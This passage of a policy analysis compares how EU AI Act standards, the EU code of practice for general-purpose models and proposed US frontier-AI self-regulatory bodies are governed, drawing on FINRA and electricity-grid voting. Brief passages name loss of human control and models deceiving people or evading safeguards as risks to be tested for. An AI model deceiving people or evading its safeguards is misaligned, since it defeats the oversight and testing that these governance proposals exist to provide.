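Since 1985, EU product law has stated essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators treat the company as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

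CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organizations, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 for AI in June 2021. Their members, national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, appoint the committee's experts, who come from companies, consultancies, universities, public agencies and civil society groups. The experts draft by consensus, which in standards work means general agreement with no sustained opposition from any important interest, so a determined minority can hold up a draft without a vote.

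A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment, and then to a formal vote of the national bodies. According to *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025), CEN and CENELEC weight these votes by population, so Germany's bodies have some of the most heavily weighted votes. If a standard passes, every member must adopt it unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

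Companies influence the vote through "mirror committees", in which each national body works out its country's position. Weighting votes by population does not limit an industry's influence the way PJM's cap on each sector's share of the vote does. A multinational can work through several national bodies at once, while a small firm usually has only its own.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timeline kept by the European Parliament's research service.

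The difficulty of the work caused part of the delay. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen of its officials had reviewed every draft a year earlier. They had found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, in place of the planned standard on quality management, because ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act use "risk" in different senses.

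In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure, aiming to have the standards by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If the public enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version.

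Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. If comments are put off and the Commission cites the first version, companies that follow it get the legal benefit while the known problems remain unfixed.

### The law waited for the standards

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed to start them only once standards and other support tools were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. That plan would have given anyone who wanted the rules to start later a reason to object to draft standards. Legislators instead set new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into certain products that other EU safety laws regulate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*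 (2026) made the change and cites the delayed standards as one reason for it. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old start date.

When the committee missed its deadlines, the EU postponed the law rather than write the rules in the committee's place. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. NERC's board has a comparable power, and when voters rejected NERC's winter standard, the board adopted one without their approval. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to write common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Nothing suggests that experts stalled on purpose, but the postponement gave companies that wanted more time another 12 to 16 months.

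The first standard to be finished, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company should organize, document and control the development of a high-risk system throughout its life. The national bodies approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. That was 41 months after the original request and 18 months after the original deadline.

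The rest of the standards requested for the Act were still unfinished that month. The draft on risk management was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, according to DIN (2026). The quality standard took about seven and a half months to go from the start of its enquiry to approval, and the Commission took another four to cite it. At the same pace, the risk management standard would take effect around the end of August 2027, about three months before companies have to comply.

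### Who fills the seats

Besides settling engineering questions, the committee has to make discretionary choices about how high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out. It therefore matters who its experts work for, and outsiders have no reliable way to find out.

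In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. That July it complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. In reply, the Commission cited a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group had started in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in that survey.

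The counts lead to opposite conclusions, perhaps partly because they treat consultants differently. An independent consultant paid by a technology company could count as "independent" in the survey and as an industry member in the campaigners' count. The Commission cannot settle the question because it has no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. That platform also holds the survey results and is closed to the public. Corporate Europe Observatory has asked for consultants to disclose their clients, which would help more than another count.

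A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that large multinationals do most of the work because they can afford teams of experienced standards experts, while smaller firms, academics and civil society groups struggle to keep up. The paper relies on studies from 2019 and 2021, so its account fits the European system in general better than this committee.

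Four organizations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in European standards work. The EU gives them a combined total of about €4.2 million a year for this work on all subjects, not only AI. The small business organization leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard and is now writing the risk management standard. The trade union confederation leads the inclusiveness group. These organizations can shape drafts, but only the national standards bodies vote on them.

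The secrecy is partly deliberate. The experts' code of conduct forbids them to reveal, without consent, who said what or whom a participant works for. Working papers stay inside the organizations. PJM, by contrast, publishes how each company voted in its senior committees, which let researchers test claims about voting blocs there. The Commission argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI developers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair argument for admitting interested parties, but it doesn't explain why their affiliations should be secret.

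On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with a meaningful review of standards before it approves them, but encourages the Commission to press the standards organizations to work more openly.

### A code written by chairs

For general-purpose models, the AI Act instead called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025, three months before their developers' duties began. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises those developers, appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly a thousand participants from AI companies, universities, the creative industries and civil society joined four working groups,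 which first met on 30 September 2024. Participants could comment on drafts and speak at meetings but had no vote.

| Date | Text | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | An outline with many open questions |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | Detailed measures and performance indicators |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 18 commitments; large-scale discrimination no longer among the risks every developer of the most capable models must assess |
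| 10 July 2025 | Final code | 12 commitments in three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

The first two chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, which contains ten of the twelve commitments, applies to the few companies whose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk". These companies must always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people.

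Some of these commitments are quite general. Commitment 8, for example, requires a company to define who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. In October 2026, more than a year after companies had signed up to this commitment, the European Commission published a legal analysis of how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The analysis concentrates on the division of responsibilities because that part most needed clarifying.

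### Who signed, and who complained

About two dozen companies signed the code of practice at the start of August 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

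Companies complained mostly about the burden of the rules. Google signed the code but warned that it and the Act could slow AI in Europe, and raised concerns about copyright and trade secrets. In early July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act.

Critics on the other side thought the companies had too much influence. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit questions online and vote for them with emoji. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected when the third draft made it optional to assess certain risks to fundamental rights. Author and publisher groups thought the copyright chapter did too little for them.

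These complaints are stronger evidence that access was unequal than that it affected the code. The chairs had a reason to question developers separately, since developers would have to carry out the measures. There was also a legal argument for the change on discrimination, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. But without a record of why the chairs made each change, outsiders cannot tell whether developers persuaded them or pressured them.

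The companies also had leverage that participants in a mandatory process lack, because they could refuse to sign. The chairs knew that the code would have little practical value if most leading developers refused. NERC's drafting teams face similar pressure from the ballot.

### Speed, content and legitimacy

| | Standards committee | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | Request in May 2023 | First meeting in September 2024 |
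| Original deadline | April 2025 | 2 May 2025 |
| First final text | June 2026 | July 2025 |
| Who settles the text | Experts by consensus, then national bodies | Independent chairs |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once cited | A way to show compliance, without that presumption |
| Drafts | Mostly internal until the public enquiry | Three, published free |

The code was about ten weeks late, and the standards committee's first text was more than a year late. The code's chairs did not need objectors to agree, which probably saved a lot of time. But the difference in delay overstates the advantage of a chair-led process, because the committee had the harder job. Its standards have to cover high-risk systems in every sector, with requirements precise enough to test. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards includes wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests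 that others can reproduce. A code for a few dozen companies could leave more to their judgment, which is partly why following it gives no presumption of conformity.

Most of the committee's delay came while experts were still drafting, before any formal vote. The European record is therefore not evidence that ballots slow down AI rules, and skipping the formal vote removed only a late step.

The standards committee has the stronger formal claim to legitimacy because it has national representation, a public enquiry and review by the Commission. In practice, the drafting of the code was easier to follow because its authors and drafts were public. Outsiders cannot tell from either process which company argued for which wording.

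### Companies ask for industry-led rules

The code is still the only detailed European text on the most capable models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on general-purpose models, and the Parliament's researchers point out that only such standards could give a presumption of conformity.

Companies want a larger role in Europe's next AI rules, as they do in the American debate over a frontier AI standards body. In September 2026, a month after the EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, leading developers called for industry-led safety standards and for coordination on the pace of frontier development. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic said fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could reduce cybersecurity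 risks without a competitive "race to the bottom". Governments were then examining recent hacking incidents that involved AI.

The proposal has a practical basis, because developers know their own models best and the standards committee has been too slow for a field that changes every few months. But it would let the companies with the most to lose from strict rules write the first version. Coordinating the pace of development is harder still, because rivals that agree to slow down could break competition law unless a public authority supervises the agreement. Smaller developers that had no part in writing the practices could also have to meet terms set by their larger competitors to stay in the market.

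## Proposals for a frontier AI standards body in the United States

The American proposals of 2026 would have AI companies pay for a private body that sets safety standards for frontier models under a federal agency's supervision. NERC is funded and supervised this way, and so is the main regulator of stockbrokers. Companies vote on each NERC standard, but none of the proposals would clearly give AI companies such a vote. They would have influence mainly through seats on the body's board, and most proposals do not explain how the board would vote.

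The idea went from a law student's article in April to a White House review in July. In between, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its newest models, and OpenAI changed a release at the government's request. Both companies called the interventions excessive.

### How FINRA works

The usual model for these proposals is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates brokerages, the firms that trade securities for customers. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every brokerage must join and that industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises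 FINRA, and then to a federal court.

The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's board to be independent of the industry. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Member firms elect some of the industry governors and vote on changes to the by-laws, but not on ordinary rules, which the board approves and sends to the SEC.

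Minor rule changes take effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules itself, a power that FERC lacks over NERC's standards.

### FINRA's record

Thomas reports that the SEC has compared this model with alternatives and consistently found that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risks of capture and protectionism. But the SEC has a stake in the comparison. FINRA's budget is almost as large as the SEC's, so without FINRA the SEC would need far more money to police more than 3,000 firms.

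Two scandals count against the model. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public. Bernie Madoff, who ran a brokerage, defrauded investors for years, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office after the scheme collapsed. The SEC missed the fraud too, so the case is also evidence against relying on the supervisor.

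Both reforms came after the damage. Thomas argues that the worst harms from AI may be irreversible and that regulators have to act before release, so later reform is a weaker defense for an AI body than for a financial one.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, an article for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, notes that FINRA, formally a private non-profit, has the equivalent of administrative law judges, who decide cases inside government agencies. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules cannot take effect without government approval. Thomas reports that some courts have indicated that the government supervisor must also be able to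 edit the rules, so an AI body whose supervisor could only accept or reject them might not survive a lawsuit.

### Two versions of the detailed design

Thomas's two articles in Lawfare, a law and security publication, set out the idea in the most detail. In the April version, Congress would create a new agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory body. The thresholds could combine computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association, as that body. Each member company would have a board seat, and independent directors approved by the agency would fill the rest.

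By July, Thomas had dropped the idea of giving each company a seat. Members would instead elect a smaller group of industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. One reason was the size of the board. If a dozen companies each had a seat, the board would need at least 13 independents for a majority, for a total of at least 25 members. Elected seats also make it harder for one company to push through a rule that suits only itself.

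However, the July version gives the industry more say in choosing the independent governors. A new one would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. The rule is meant to produce governors whom companies respect, but with five industry governors, it would also let any three reject every candidate. Thomas does not explain what would happen to a seat if the two groups could not agree on a candidate.

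Staff would draft the rules and the board would approve them. The supervising agency could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the body working, because without it the companies' best strategy would be to write one acceptable set of rules and stop.

Thomas proposes that Congress turn part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, into a regulator that would supervise the standards body. The SEC knows how to oversee private regulators but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological dangers. Thomas argues that no supervisor would be free of politics, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The standards body's independence would therefore have to come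 from its board, whose members would serve staggered terms of more than four years and could be removed only by the board itself.

This protection is limited because a politically controlled supervisor could still reject or replace the board's rules. Thomas would restrict that power by subject, require public comment and written reasons, and let courts review disputes.

The July article also changes the proposed funding source from fees on AI developers to a charge on companies that sell computing power. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold much of the budget. The budget would have to cover engineers at roughly $1 million a year each, far above government salaries.

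Companies would have to join if they maintained a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Thomas wants the supervisor to update this threshold, because members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage. Foreign developers would have to meet the rules but could not vote or hold board seats.

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including higher pay, industry funding and faster procedures, but argues that it has never done so. Congress has never granted all of them together, but some federal bank regulators are already funded by fees from banks and set their own pay scales.

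### Google and Hassabis

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), funded by industry and governed by a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. The paper cites NERC and FINRA as precedents, but it does not specify how many board seats each group would hold or whether members would vote on rules, as they do at NERC.

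FARO would start by having each developer publish its own safety framework and an outside auditor check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would confirm to FARO that it had kept to the framework. The auditors would report to FARO confidentially, after the developer had a chance to fix problems. Audits against common technical standards would come later.

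Until then, a company could pass an audit by following weak rules that it had written itself. It is also unclear how much of this would be compulsory. The paper describes existing self-regulatory bodies as writing binding rules, but Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "independent, voluntary" in the post *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

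Google would reserve this regime for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and similar risks, and would leave most other uses of AI to existing or amended laws. An article in Tech Policy Press, *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that this lets the company help define which harms deserve attention. The board proposed for FARO would not settle that objection, because the boundary would be set before the board first met.

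Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body in a separate essay published on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the funding. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

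The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model was deceiving people or evading its safeguards. The body would update them perhaps every three months, and would eventually write tests that companies could not see in advance. It would also choose the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models. If companies dominated the board, they could decide which rivals the rules covered. Thomas gives this power to the supervisor because of that risk. Hassabis does not name the supervising agency or say how the board would make decisions.

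### The White House plan

Hassabis wanted the body to be running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea. Within days Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2026), that the administration was considering a regulator similar to FINRA that would report to the SEC. According to the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it.

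The plan would give a larger part in setting standards to AI companies and to Wall Street firms, which worried about cyberattacks. Unlike most of the American proposals, it would have a group of customers help write the rules. But the officials had not decided which tests the body would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration later circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers, but the effort stalled. The president does not appear to have issued any order creating the body by early December. Thomas argues that only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement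 that protects companies from antitrust suits, and agencies could limit their purchases to companies that follow its standards.

### Objections and alternatives

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets six conditions that any federal law should meet. Developers could advise on standards but not set them alone, and a government agency would have the final authority to set and enforce them. Models would have to pass real tests before release, with public results. The government would check compliance itself until a market of private auditors existed, and would keep the power to act when private auditors failed. The law would also have to define a procedure for restricting a dangerous model, and could displace state law only narrowly. ARI does not say whether there should be a private standards body.

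ARI bases its case on the companies' own record, reporting that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its safety commitments over the past two years. This record is evidence against letting companies write and rewrite the standard, as the first stage of Google's plan would, but it is weaker evidence against Thomas's July design, in which an agency must approve each rule and can impose its own.

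Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, accept that a body modeled on FINRA could work but would divide its work. The standards that define a safe model would be funded only from outside the industry, while companies would pay for shared testing tools. Independent institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organization RAND working with a civil liberties group, would run the tests. Companies would sign multiyear agreements tying their funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

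AI companies paying their own evaluators have been compared to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds, an arrangement that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits best where AI companies could choose among competing evaluators, as issuers choose among rating agencies. It fits less well for a single compulsory body, because its members could not switch to a competitor, just as brokerages cannot switch from FINRA. Members could still influence such a body in other ways.

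Nguyen and colleagues propose outside money but do not say who would provide it. Congress is the obvious candidate, but Thomas wanted industry funding because appropriations are unstable. Nguyen and colleagues also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, but do not explain what the holders of those seats could decide.

Other proposals would skip the private body. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of 23 July, would have Congress set national requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on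 a developer's size.

| Proposal | Who pays | Board | Who votes | What binds | Supervisor | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | AI developers | One seat per company, plus independents | Not stated | Rules the agency accepts, with fines and suspensions | New agency | Body can suspend a model; agency can sue if it does not |
| Thomas, July | Computing providers | Independents outnumber industry by two or three | Companies elect industry governors; board approves rules, threshold not stated | Rules the agency approves, with fines and suspensions | Part of CAISI, turned into a regulator | Agency can suspend a model; no separate fast procedure |
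| Google | Industry | Independents and industry; numbers not stated | Not stated | Audits voluntary at first, binding rules implied later | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Companies' own response plans; the body's powers not stated |
| Hassabis | Mostly industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not stated | Nothing at first; later a test before US release | Federal, agency not stated | Body could coordinate a slowdown; who decides not stated |
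| White House plan | Undecided | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | SEC, role undecided | Not stated |
| ARI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mandatory standards with penalties | Government agency with final authority | Defined procedure to restrict or pause a model; details not stated |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Outsiders for standards, industry for testing tools | Seats for allies and public interest groups | Not stated | Agreements on funding and access | SEC could be reasonable | Not stated |

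None of the seven proposals states what share of votes a rule would need to pass, though this would matter as much as the number of seats. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, a simple majority would let the independents pass a rule that every industry governor opposed. A two-thirds requirement would let the industry governors block the rule by voting together, because the independents would be one vote short.

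The emergency provisions also lack detail. In Thomas's July design, a company that disputes a finding goes through a settlement process, then formal adjudication, the board, the supervisor and a federal court. The article does not specify whether the public could keep using the model during the dispute. Hassabis's proposed slowdown would be the most drastic power in any of the proposals, and it would need an exemption from competition law.

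Thomas expects the body to have perhaps a dozen member companies, while FINRA has more than 3,200, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. The article supports the model but argues that the small number makes capture a more serious problem, so members should not decide who has to join. Thomas also sees an advantage, because the public and the supervisor could watch a dozen companies closely. Thomas also expects rivals to want each other's models scrutinized. That should help enforce rules that burden some companies more than others, but not a rule that all of them dislike.

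### What already exists

The Frontier Model Forum coordinates its members' work on risk. In April it included every major American developer except xAI, but it had no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, according to Thomas.

A more formal process began in June. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is writing a framework for managing risks from frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites companies, government, universities and civil society groups to take part. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project.

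INCITS approves standards by ballot, which makes this the American effort closest to NERC's process. Compliance with the resulting standards will be voluntary, but Google suggests that its proposed body could base rules on the Forum's guidelines and on ANSI standards. A standard that companies had approved at INCITS could then become binding without a new vote, so who joins the committee now could matter later. As in Europe, membership will probably depend partly on who can afford to send experts.

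The government's own testing program is also voluntary, and its terms are not public. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the White House to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models.

On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Webindia123 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

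The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

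These auditors resemble the rating agencies of 2008 more closely than FINRA does, because each company picks and pays its own auditor. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI audits, asks who will check the auditors. Desai's firm would benefit from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the question is fair because the accord creates no common body to check them.

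Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If the White House did so without first agreeing on a common standard, the first binding American rules on frontier AI safety could be six sets of controls, each written by the company it covered.

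## Which lessons from electricity carry over to AI

If Congress or the president replaces AI companies' own controls with a common standards body, someone will have to decide who votes on its rules, how votes are counted and what happens when a proposal fails. PJM, NERC and the other grid bodies have already made these choices. Some of their lessons apply to AI better than others, mainly because generators and distributors want opposite things from price rules, while rival AI developers may all prefer light rules.

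### Earlier comparisons

The most direct case for copying NERC is Covino's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, published by CEPA. Covino thinks AI developers might accept a similar arrangement as the lesser evil, with the Frontier Model Forum as the starting point. Covino concedes that critics have valid concerns about capture and lax standards, and that the grid's arrangement took decades to develop.

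The law article *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) argues that self-regulation was good enough for the old grid, but that NERC is failing to adopt the methods that a grid running on wind and solar power needs.

The nuclear industry has a better record. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, as part of an unusually effective system of self-regulation. The institute once forced out two top executives of a plant owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Its power therefore depended partly on a government agency that could revoke licenses.

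An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts that an AI version of FINRA would come under increasing government control, as private regulators in finance did. In the 1930s the head of the SEC wanted the government to hold its power over those regulators in reserve, like a loaded "shotgun" behind the door, and never use it. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules. The article favors several specialized bodies instead, each under an agency that knows its subject.

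These writers mostly compare legal structures. The electricity votes add evidence about how such a body behaves once its members disagree.

### Who defines the sectors

PJM's members pick their own sector, and some have disputed these choices. RTO Insider reported that the utilities Exelon and FirstEnergy asked PJM to police sector selection after an affiliate of LS Power voted improperly in the senior committees.

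A sector can also be too broad to represent anyone. In the June 2026 vote on cutting off large customers, only 15 of the more than 300 members of the "other suppliers" sector took part, according to consumer advocates' slides published by PJM (2026). Eleven of them took a side on PJM's proposal, and those companies controlled a fifth of the score. The rule was about data centers, but Amazon was the only data center company with a vote.

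AI companies would be harder to sort than power companies. Google, for example, trains frontier models, rents out computing power, designs chips and builds AI into its own products. Evaluators, the organizations that test models, may risk their next project if they vote against developers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each company decides whether to give evaluators access to its models, one release at a time.

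For these reasons the supervising agency should do the sorting, just as Thomas would have it decide which developers must join. Each corporate group should have only one vote in the whole body, a stricter limit than NERC's one vote per segment. An evaluator that claims to be independent should have to show who owns and pays it.

### An invented vote on testing

A hypothetical standards body has five equal sectors and uses PJM's formula. It votes on a rule that would require developers to have an outside evaluator test a frontier model before release, and nine of the twelve developers vote no.

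In the last two columns, six of those nine each own another company, which joins a second sector and also votes no there. These companies are cloud businesses in one column and testing firms in the other.

| Sector | Yes | No | Score | Six affiliates among suppliers | Six affiliates among evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 3 | 9 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Companies deploying AI | 24 | 16 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
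| Chip and cloud suppliers | 6 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Independent evaluators | 9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.563 |
| Public-interest groups | 18 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Total | 60 | 34 | 3.150 | 2.983 | 2.813 |
| Result at 3.335 | | | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Result at 3.0 | | | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Result at 58% (2.9) | | | Passes | Passes | Fails |

These totals fall close to the thresholds by design, and a more lopsided vote would come out the same way under all three.

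Affiliates change the vote most among the evaluators because that sector is small. Adding six turns a vote of 9 to 1 into 9 to 7. At 58 percent, the opponents would need 13 affiliates among the suppliers to defeat the rule, and one company could own all 13 if there were no limit. If each developer could register only one, all nine opponents together would lower the total to 2.936, and the rule would still pass.

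### The threshold

PJM's passing threshold of 3.335 out of 5 lets any two united sectors block a proposal. Under the same threshold, an AI standards body that gave developers and their suppliers a sector each would let them block every testing rule. When PJM's members deadlock, an older rule stays in force, but a new AI body would have no older rule, so a deadlock would leave companies free to release their models untested.

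That is a reason to lower the threshold, but a lower threshold also makes weak rules easier to pass. The three industry sectors in the example can reach 3.0 together, so at 58 percent they could adopt a weak test even if every evaluator and public-interest group voted against it. A weak test could be worse than none if companies used it as evidence that their models were safe.

New York's weights would solve this problem, because its two supplier sectors together have just enough weight to block any motion. An AI body could give evaluators and public-interest groups the suppliers' 21.5 percent each, and give each of the three industry sectors 19 percent. The invented rule would then pass with 64.4 percent. If the evaluators included six developer affiliates, it would get 57.1 percent and fail, so extra weight does not protect a sector that developers can join.

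Blumsack suggests another formula for PJM, in which a proposal passes if a majority of the sectors support it. The invented rule would pass under this formula in all three columns, because deployers, evaluators and public-interest groups each favor it. Adding members to a sector can change the result only if it flips that sector's majority. But the three industry sectors could pass a weak rule by themselves, so the formula would also need to require, for example, the support of at least one non-industry sector.

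### Binding or advisory votes

PJM's advisory votes delayed its capacity rules by months, while its members' binding vote on reserve rules has contributed to a delay of years. The law also supports limiting the power of votes on AI standards. A private body's rules need government approval, so a vote could at most decide which rules reach the agency.

An advisory vote has to give the board useful information. In 2025, PJM's board could learn little from twelve separate ballots on data centers about which compromise members would accept. Blumsack recommends ranked ballots for this kind of vote. An AI board should also have to explain in writing any decision that departs from the vote's result.

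Voters should not decide whether their votes are published. On 13 May 2025, PJM's members voted to keep a detailed voting report private, with a score of 4.107 (PJM, 2025). Transmission owners supported the motion 11 to 0, and only the distributors opposed it, by 11 to 8. An AI standards body with a dozen developers would need to publish company-level votes even more than PJM does.

### Who may propose

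At PJM, customers need some suppliers' votes before work on a new subject can begin. An AI standards body with the same requirement could avoid a subject without voting down a rule. The supervising agency, or any one sector, should therefore be able to put a subject on the agenda.

New England's "jump ball" rule goes further by putting a rival proposal before FERC if it has enough stakeholder support. A similar rule would suit an AI standards body whose board leaned toward industry, because the agency overseeing that body would see a stricter version that someone had already drafted. But outsiders can only draft a good test if they know what the models can do. Without the guaranteed access that Nguyen and colleagues want, a right to propose alternatives would mostly benefit developers.

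Thomas adapts one part of NERC, its technical committee, to get knowledge out of the companies. Developers would name safety officers to a similar committee, which could warn the board directly about new risks. Because the officers would still work for the companies they might report on, the arrangement would depend on protecting them from retaliation.

### When a vote fails

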